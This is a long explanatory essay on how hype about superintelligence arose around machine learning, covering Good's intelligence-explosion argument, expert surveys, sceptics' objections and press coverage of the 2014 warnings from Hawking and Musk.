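# Superintelligence hype around machine learning: how it arose, and how evidence of narrow systems was used against it

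## Narrow, general and superhuman AI: the terms and the course of events

In the 2010s, progress in machine learning persuaded some well-known scientists, philosophers and company heads that artificial intelligence far more capable than any person was coming. Meanwhile, economists and consultants forecast that machines would take over a large share of existing jobs. Critics of both predictions pointed to the systems that firms and public bodies were using, most of which did a single task and depended on hand-labelled data. The dispute is hard to judge because participants often conflated what the systems of a given year could do with what later systems would be able to do. A careful test of a 2017 system can establish what that system could do, but it may be weak evidence about a system of 2025.

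Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To filter junk mail the older way, an engineer writes rules, such as blocking a particular sender or any message that contains a certain phrase. With machine learning, the engineer starts with a formula that has many adjustable numbers and runs it on thousands of old messages that people have marked as junk or not. A procedure changes the numbers little by little until the outputs agree with the marks. Learning from marked examples is called "supervised" learning. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, in which each layer works on the output of the one before. At first, few machine-learning practitioners thought of their methods as a way to build a mind. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) recalls that machine-learning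 researchers of the 1990s and 2000s aimed at specific tasks and were quick to distinguish their work from "AI", which then had a bad reputation.

### Breadth and skill

A narrow AI system performs one task, or a small family of tasks, and is of no use for anything else. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The mathematician I. J. Good had already described a similar idea in 1965, an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

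The board game Go illustrates the difference between narrow, general and superhuman intelligence. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, defeated the world's top players in 2016 and 2017, and an ordinary club player would have no chance against it. But the club player can drive a car, explain the defeat to a friend and learn chess. AlphaGo could do none of these things, and could not even transfer its skill to similar board games, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out. The club player therefore has general intelligence and AlphaGo does not, although AlphaGo is much better at Go. A superintelligence would outperform the best people at Go, law, chemistry and nearly everything else that people do with their minds.

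It follows that "narrow" does not mean "weak". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists chess, Go, shogi and the prediction of protein shapes among the tasks at which machines have convincingly passed people, and notes that computers passed them at arithmetic long ago. Breadth and skill are separate quantities, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, accordingly put them on separate axes. Their grid, slightly shortened and with their examples of 2023, looks like this:

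| Level of skill | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
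| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None in 2023 (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a program that writes English is compared only with adults who are fluent in English. For a general system, the threshold applies to most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo is placed one level below its successor, AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the same scheme but rates AlphaGo as superhuman. Perhaps AlphaGo was placed lower because it lost one of its five games against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. The difference matters little here, since both programs are classed as narrow.

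The older label "weak AI" has added to the confusion. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) treats it as a synonym for narrow AI, as do many writers. But its opposite, "strong AI", comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. That claim is separate from how broad or skilled a system is, and a system could be superhuman at everything without settling whether it has a mind.

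The general column is more disputed than the narrow one, because people disagree about how many tasks a system must manage and how well. Much of the disagreement concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits a paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 with the explicit claim that such models have a form of general intelligence. That paper showed the model solving novel problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further and argued that the best chatbots already were AGI, because generality is what counts and the chatbots had it. Morris and colleagues answered that a model which can do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general in the required sense. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans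 at most economically ...". Morris and colleagues object that a system usually has to be deployed to produce economic value, and that a firm may leave a capable system unused for legal or social reasons.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace this argument with a number. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide it into ten abilities worth ten points each, and test each ability with tasks adapted from psychological test batteries for people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. A system can evidently be well ahead of most people in some respects and still fall short of the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026)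 adds that the standard does not specify whether a system can pass if it performs only when prompted.

Any forecast of "human-level AI" has the same vagueness. Mitchell quotes a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". The mid-2020s have come, and whether Legg was right depends a good deal on which of these definitions one uses.

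### Hype, and claims that come true late

Hype is a claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence available when someone makes it. A claim can therefore be hype even if the speaker is sincere or the claim later proves true. The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) gives a similar definition in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*. She defines hype as exaggerating a technology's benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that obscures its risks or invites conclusions unwarranted by the evidence so far. She calls the exaggeration of danger "alarmism" instead. This distinction is hard to apply to superintelligence, because people who promise such a machine and people who warn of it both claim that it is coming, and they need the same evidence to support that claim.

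Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, draws no such line. She counts any claim about what an AI system is or can do as hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Taken strictly, this definition would make nearly every forecast hype, since nobody can run an experiment on a machine that does not exist yet. Intemann avoids this problem by arguing that all science goes beyond its data, and that what matters is whether it goes too far, which depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Her example is a biologist who warned about a chemical in baby bottles based on a limited study in mice. One might reasonably accept weaker evidence when infants' health is at stake. People who warn about superintelligence can appeal to the same reasoning, which would justify precautions but would not make any particular date for its arrival more probable.

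A claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in a talk to operations researchers that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. In an email exchange about the prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called it and the three predictions that accompanied it "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. He had a point, because anyone who thought in 1957 that no computer would ever play such chess was wrong. But the programs of 1957 gave poor grounds for the ten-year deadline, and Deep Blue's later victory does not change that.

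Simon also made both kinds of claim, about the present and about the future, in the same speech. He told the meeting that there were "now in the world machines that think", and that in the visible future they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. Later progress cannot make his claim about the machines of 1957 true, but his prediction had no date and could still prove correct.

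### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine has done it. Chess, for example, impressed people less after a computer could play it at champion level. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed the idea in a sentence usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a list of his adages and coinages, Tesler corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The correction matters because he was talking about people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to find another name for whatever a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do.

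There is some experimental evidence for a habit of this kind. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes studies by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who had noticed how defensively people talked about AlphaGo's victories. They gave about half of some 800 participants an article on the AI revolution and the rest an article on trees, then asked everyone how essential each of twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. The researchers had also expected this group to give lower ratings to logic and language, but it did not. The results therefore support only part of the usual account, and participants rated what is essential to being human, which is not quite the same as what counts as intelligence.

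Striking a task off the list is not always a mistake either. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a history that says many of the first AI researchers believed that whoever found the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue played great chess but did nothing else, so a critic who concluded that chess does not require general intelligence had learned something from the machine. Critics are more suspect when they name a test in advance, see a machine pass it, and then name another without conceding anything. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI has become "a constantly moving goalpost" in this way, and they try to stop this with a fixed score.

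### Two earlier cycles and the years since 2012

The enthusiasm of the 2010s had two predecessors. The first ran from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to the early 1970s. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Others were less optimistic, and in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% put human-level systems more than fifty years off. Official reviewers in Britain and the United States then judged the field's prospects very poor, funding fell, and the first "AI winter" began. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules drawn from specialists. One of them, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.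 *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel at which some researchers were already uneasy. Expert systems proved brittle, failing in situations that their rules did not cover, and by the end of the decade there was a second winter. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Muehlhauser concludes that this second wave was mainly about useful narrow products rather than human-level AI. He grants that the evidence is mixed, and Mitchell does describe the American government's programme of the time as funding progress towards general AI. But the collection of forecasts he examined, which may be a biased sample, contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and those were based on trends in computing power and had little to do with expert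 systems. If he is right, the familiar argument that experts have repeatedly promised human-level AI and repeatedly failed rests on only one clear case before the 1990s.

The wave of hype about superintelligence and jobs began with deep learning, which took off in 2012, when a deep neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Forecasts of mass job loss appeared from 2013 until about 2019, and warnings about superintelligence reached a wide public from 2014, when Bostrom published his book on the subject. Between 2016 and 2021 sceptics gathered evidence against these claims. In mid-2021 Mitchell described networks that reached right answers through accidental regularities in their training data and made unpredictable errors when the situation changed. By then AI systems were becoming less narrow. From 2020, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-3, large language models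 trained to predict text could do many different tasks without separate training for each. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level of general AI, and in 2025 GPT-5 still fell well short of a well-educated adult. As of December 2026, the leading general-purpose models write software, prove new theorems and work through long tasks as agents. Whether they amount to AGI is still disputed, and no public system yet greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains.

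## The argument that machine learning would lead to superintelligence

Learning machines attracted large claims from the beginning. In July 1958 the US Navy, which had paid for the work, showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron, an early neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In the demonstration, an IBM computer learned in about fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a Times headline from a few days later, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", and describes the machine itself as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images. Rosenblatt made similar claims himself. In his laboratory's bulletin, Rosenblatt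 (1958) wrote that a machine would soon exist that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, was more careful. His checkers program scored positions with a formula and adjusted the formula's weights as it played, partly against a copy of itself. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn to beat its programmer in eight or ten hours of play, and in 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong human player. These results refuted the old reassurance that a machine can never do better than its maker, but Samuel drew no larger conclusion from them. In a published reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he insisted that machines have no will and only carry out people's intentions. I. J. Good was more hopeful about such programs. He granted that programs for checkers and theorem proving had not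 yet produced much original thought, but added that better computers and better programming were greatly speeding up the work (Good, 1962).

### Good's argument and its successors

Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument that nearly all later writers on superintelligence have used. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many later quotations leave out. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He also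 expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", so neural networks were part of the argument from the start, though the networks of 1965 were tiny.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea a wider audience and a new name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew this evidence was shaky, and reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while others thought they might be ten billion times too weak. He also wrote that the forecast could fail if hardware leveled off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. There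 would then be very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the singularity to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI by about 2030. According to *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), Kurzweil based the date on when it would become possible to simulate an entire human brain. Others relied on processor speed alone. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later marked the article obsolete and abandoned both the date and the reasoning from hardware. Chalmers, a philosopher, was sympathetic to the argument but doubted these dates. He thought the bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

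Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took up the idea of an intelligence explosion and asked how fast it would go and whether people could control it. Bostrom treated the rate of improvement as the effort applied to making a system smarter, divided by the system's resistance to being improved. Growth can become very steep once the system supplies most of the effort. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) calculates that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Bostrom's best-known example of the control problem is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. If it became capable enough, it might turn every available resource, including people, into paper clips without anyone having intended harm.

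Few of these ideas were new. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credits Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. It also suggests that the book resonated because AI had recently made striking advances. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, but many of his readers encountered the argument in the same years that they were hearing about breakthroughs.

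### The argument in steps

Without its dates and its paper clips, the argument comes to this:

1. Machines can reach the human level in intellectual work.
2. Designing AI is intellectual work, so such machines can do it.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find.
4. Therefore machine capability will run far past ours.

Chalmers supports the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a simulated brain that behaves like a person would be human-level AI. This gives some reason to think that human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't show when it will arrive, and Chalmers allows that it could take centuries. The argument doesn't involve machine learning, so someone could accept it and still believe that deep learning won't lead to human-level AI.

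The second step follows almost automatically if the first covers all intellectual work. It could also happen before the first, because a loop of improvement requires only skill at designing AI, and a system might be excellent at AI research but poor at law or conversation.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, which is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that a machine at the human level scores 100 on some scale, and that its first redesign of itself adds 10 points. The improved machine then attempts another redesign, and so on. Let each gain be a fixed multiple of the gain before it. The scores develop as follows:

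| Each gain as a multiple of the last | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 360 | 1,967 | 11,919 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 145 | 149 | 150 |

The threshold is a multiple of 1, above which the score grows faster and faster. Below it, the machine keeps improving itself forever but never passes a fixed ceiling, which is 150 for a multiple of 0.8 and would be 200 for 0.9. Showing that AI can improve AI is therefore not enough, since that is true in every row. Defenders have to show that the machine's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Chalmers calls this kind of assumption the proportionality thesis and considered it the most promising target for critics. None of the 27 people who commented on his paper in a special journal issue concentrated on it.

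The length of each round also matters. In Yudkowsky's version, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. These intervals add up to four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings if there were no physical limits. But rounds could just as well get longer. If the first took a year and each later one took 50% longer than the one before, even the runaway row of the table would need 113 years for its first ten rounds and more than 6,500 for the next ten, which would be too slow to seem like an explosion to anyone living through it.

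Thorstad argues that the second pattern is the normal one, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The density of transistors on computer chips kept doubling, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry made up the difference with far more money and staff. Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from a steep curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

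Good's argument could still be right despite the chip figures. Progress continued for more than forty years because effort grew as fast as difficulty, and in Good's loop effort grows by itself, since every better machine is also a better researcher. It is unclear whether effort or difficulty would grow faster. Data on human researchers can show how quickly ideas became harder to find, but not how much research a machine would add, and before the 2020s there was hardly any evidence on that.

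### How deep learning came into it

This argument does not single out machine learning, and few experts did when deep learning was new. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked researchers in late 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level machines. Respondents could choose several. About 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, which ranked fourth. Almost 18% chose "no method will ever contribute". Three results then connected the argument to deep learning.

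The first was the ImageNet contest of 2012, in which programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a deep network on 1.2 million photographs labelled by people. The right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15% of the test pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. This showed that a network could find useful visual features by itself, and that an old method worked far better with more data and faster processors. It left open whether the network understood the pictures, and whether the same method would work for planning or reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large computing society, criticised press reports that treated each advance as a leap towards general human-level intelligence,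 and the respected public figures who tolerated or endorsed such reports.

In 2015 DeepMind reported a second result, a program that learned to play 49 old Atari video games. It received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and had to work out by trial and error which moves raised the score. On 29 of the games it reached more than 75% of the score of a professional human tester. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things in the right order before earning any points, it scored nothing. DeepMind used the same learning method and settings for every game, which was new and impressive. But it trained a new network for each game, and a network that had mastered one game could not play another. People who saw an early general intelligence in the Atari player confused the learning method, which was fairly general, with the systems it produced, which were all narrow.

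The Atari player also looked more like Bostrom's imagined machine than an image classifier did, because it took actions to make its score as high as possible. In a 2017 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin, both sceptics, wrote that this approach was perhaps the best match in AI at the time for the paper-clip example, with paper clips in place of points. They added that even DeepMind's scientists considered the technology thoroughly primitive for more complex tasks.

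The third result was AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016. Go has far too many positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players choose moves largely by a judgement they find hard to put into words. AlphaGo's networks learned a substitute for that judgement, first from about thirty million positions in games between strong human players and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. So a machine could acquire expert intuition, at least where the rules are fixed, each game has a definite result and practice games are easy to generate. Most work outside games has none of these advantages. Self-play's resemblance to Good's loop was tempting but superficial. AlphaGo got better by competing with itself until it surpassed the players it had learned from, but it improved only at Go, and DeepMind's engineers still had to improve the procedure by which it learned.

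### What researchers expected

Writers on both sides appealed to expert opinion. Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They invited 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within thirty years of that point. These are the medians by group:

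| Group | Replies | Year of a 50% chance of a human-level machine | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
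| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

The people at the general-intelligence conferences, who had chosen to work on the subject, supplied 42% of the replies and pulled the totals towards their views. The most cited authors are a better guide to the field, but there were only 29 of them. Their answers still suggest that mainstream researchers did not think the idea absurd. Their median estimates were an even chance of human-level machines by 2050 and an even chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. They gave a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines.

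In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to all 1,634 authors at two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015 and received 352 replies. Their survey used a higher standard, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching it within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents thought a rapid explosion unlikely, giving a median probability of 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of that milestone. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2019 with a slightly easier standard, "every or almost every task", and reported a 50% chance by 2060 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

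The agreement between these surveys makes the dates look firmer than they are. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a logically similar question, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the estimate rose from 45 years to 122. Researchers who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected the all-tasks milestone in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. The answers about the respondents' own profession are stranger still, with median estimates for automating the work of an AI researcher ranging from 80 years among Europeans to 124 among North Americans. If machines could do every task in 45 years, they could also do AI research by then, and the second step of Good's argument depends on their ability to do it. Either many respondents did not believe that step or, more probably, they had never compared their answers.

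### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, set out to show that Bostrom's surveys had misled the public. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent one question to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for long and significant work in the field, and 80 answered. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article ran in MIT Technology Review under the claim that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity.

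In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell mainly objected that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about any threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about it, and more than half of the top-cited authors who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machines on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and his answer was counted as evidence that he was not worried. Bostrom too thought the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

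Dafoe and Russell were right that the two sets of results agree. If the most cited authors gave human-level machines an even chance by 2050 and expected superintelligence later, most of them would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016. That category was also too wide to be very useful, because it grouped someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 with someone who expected it in 2500. Etzioni did establish the narrower point that hardly any of these senior researchers believed the recent successes of deep learning meant superintelligence within 25 years. This was worth knowing in 2016, when some readers had that impression. Dafoe and Russell went too far themselves when they suggested that an equally good headline would have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, because respondents who were made to choose a date had not said that the event was certain.

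In his response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining disagreements, he wrote that "time will tell".

### Objections to the first step

Dubhashi and Lappin attacked the reasons for expecting human-level machines at all. Kurzweil and others had reasoned from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to a similar growth in AI. Dubhashi and Lappin called this a misplaced analogy. The law describes hardware, physics will eventually end it, and progress in AI comes in irregular and often unexpected spurts. This is a good objection to Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates, but it does little to weaken the argument, since Chalmers had already rejected hardware trends as a guide and kept all the steps. Hardware was still relevant, because Dubhashi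 and Lappin themselves name faster processors and large amounts of data as the driving force behind deep learning.

They also said that almost all the recent advances were supervised and so depended on large stocks of labelled examples, whereas most of the world's data has no labels. The advances were also confined to narrow tasks such as recognising images, and going from there to superintelligence seemed to them "more than fanciful". This was a largely accurate description of the systems of 2017, but defenders could reply that they had never said otherwise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) had already made a similar complaint, that an earlier group of sceptics might be answering arguments they had heard from other people. As a warning, Dafoe and Russell cited Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933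 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Rutherford's mistake shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is possible, but not how often this happens, and Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake with his ten-year deadline for computer chess. The defenders' reply also limits what they can infer from AlphaGo. If the narrowness of the systems of 2017 is no evidence against later superintelligence, then AlphaGo's brilliance is not much evidence for it, and anyone who had pointed to AlphaGo as a sign of what was coming could hardly dismiss the fact that it played only Go. Dubhashi and Lappin had a strong case against people who reasoned that way. Their case was weaker when they moved from current methods to the foreseeable future, since a new method could remove the need for labels, and from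 2020 large language models did remove much of it.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made a more basic objection, that there is no single human level of intelligence. He thought intelligence consists of many separate abilities, rather than being a ladder with mice below us and superintelligence above. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator already surpasses people at arithmetic. He concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton CITP's blog, accepted that there are many abilities but rejected his conclusion. It argued that playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is plainly better at it than the blogger, because he is better at each of those skills.

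This answer seems correct about meaning, since Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains and does not require a single scale. But the baseball example does not address Kelly's further argument that engineers always face trade-offs and that no one machine can do everything well. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at all physical tasks. Kelly's argument is about what people can build, so evidence could refute it. A defender can answer that programs combine more easily than engines do, and that one system could call on many specialised ones. Kelly himself expected engineers to combine different kinds of machine thinking into complex "societies of mind", and denied only that any one of them would surpass people in everything.

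### Objections to the loop

On the later steps, Dubhashi and Lappin observed that deep-learning algorithms do not "work in a recursive self-improvement loop". This was true, but Good's loop starts only when machines are good enough at designing machines, so both sides would have expected it to be absent in 2017. The observation counts against anyone who thought the explosion had begun, but leaves open whether it would begin later. By 2026, researchers could at least look for an answer in how much AI was speeding up AI research.

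Dubhashi and Lappin also wrote that the case for danger rests on "mere logical possibility", and that the probability of a singularity in the foreseeable future is exceedingly small. They said that most researchers at the forefront of the field agreed. The surveys support them only if the foreseeable future is short. A median of 10% for an explosion within two years of human-level machines is low, but few people would call it exceedingly small, and the most cited authors gave superintelligence an even chance over thirty years. The rest of their article accepts forecasts that automation could eliminate up to half of the jobs in some Western countries, although those forecasts also went well beyond anything that the systems of the time had done.

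Kelly's objections bear more directly on the third step. He found no evidence that the performance of AI was growing exponentially, and wrote that only the inputs were. When he put this to Kurzweil, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each additional level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so "we can expect to add levels linearly". He still expected human-level AI in 2029. Kelly took such linear progress as almost the opposite of an explosion, and given Kurzweil's description, he had a point. Steady gains from exponentially growing effort correspond to the middle row of the table, where the score rises by the same amount each round. Good could still be right if machines that had reached the human level then added to the effort faster than the levels became harder, but Kurzweil's answer gives no reason to expect that.

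Kelly also asked why the limit of intelligence should be far above human level. He reasoned that every other physical quantity is finite, so people might already be near the maximum. Chalmers had conceded that physics rules out infinite growth, but he thought human brains were unlikely to be close to the physical limit. Go provides a small piece of evidence for his view. People had studied the game for more than two thousand years, yet AlphaGo found good moves that its human opponents had not considered. We can't tell from one board game how much room for improvement there is in science or politics, but the result makes it hard to believe that human skill is close to the limit in every field.

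Kelly's last objection was to "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Learning how cells age requires experiments, however much thought goes into it, and those experiments have to wait for the cells to age. This is a serious objection to the promise that a superintelligence would cure every disease within months. It is weaker against the loop itself, because most experiments in AI research consist of running programs. But those programs take a lot of computing time, and a machine with better ideas would still have to wait for the results.

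## How warnings, companies and the press spread the expectation

The papers of Good and Chalmers had few readers outside universities. Most other people met the idea of superintelligence in the news, often linked to a famous name or a company's latest result. Researchers usually published a paper, and their employer put out a shorter and more confident announcement. Journalists then wrote from the announcement or from one another's stories. Politicians and investors reacted to some of the coverage, but few stories led to new money for more research. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 are the best example of attention leading to funding, and the coverage of Facebook's negotiating chatbots in 2017 is the best example of a claim changing between the paper and the headline.

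### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

On 1 May 2014 The Independent, a British newspaper, published an article by Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The headline named only Hawking, the most famous of the four, so the piece is known as *Stephen Hawking* (2014). Written while *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine, was in cinemas, it warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". The four listed self-driving cars, Siri and a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as signs of rapid progress. They also summarized Good's argument and added that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. Siri was evidence about the systems of 2014 and did not affect the strength of the argument about later machines. The four gave no date for superintelligence. They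 wanted more research into avoiding the risks, which they said hardly anyone was doing outside four non-profit institutes.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave a more vivid warning. Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) reports that he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI could be mankind's "biggest existential threat". He also suggested some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. Headlines featured the demon comparison rather than this practical suggestion.

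Hawking made his best-known remark about AI in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about his new system for typing and speaking, which used a basic form of machine learning to suggest his next word. He answered that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race, and the BBC headlined its article *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The article was fairer than its headline, since it also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the maker of a chatbot called Cleverbot, who thought people would stay in charge of the technology for a good while. But Carpenter also expected full AI within a few decades, so he disagreed with Hawking about the danger and hardly at all about whether full AI would arrive.

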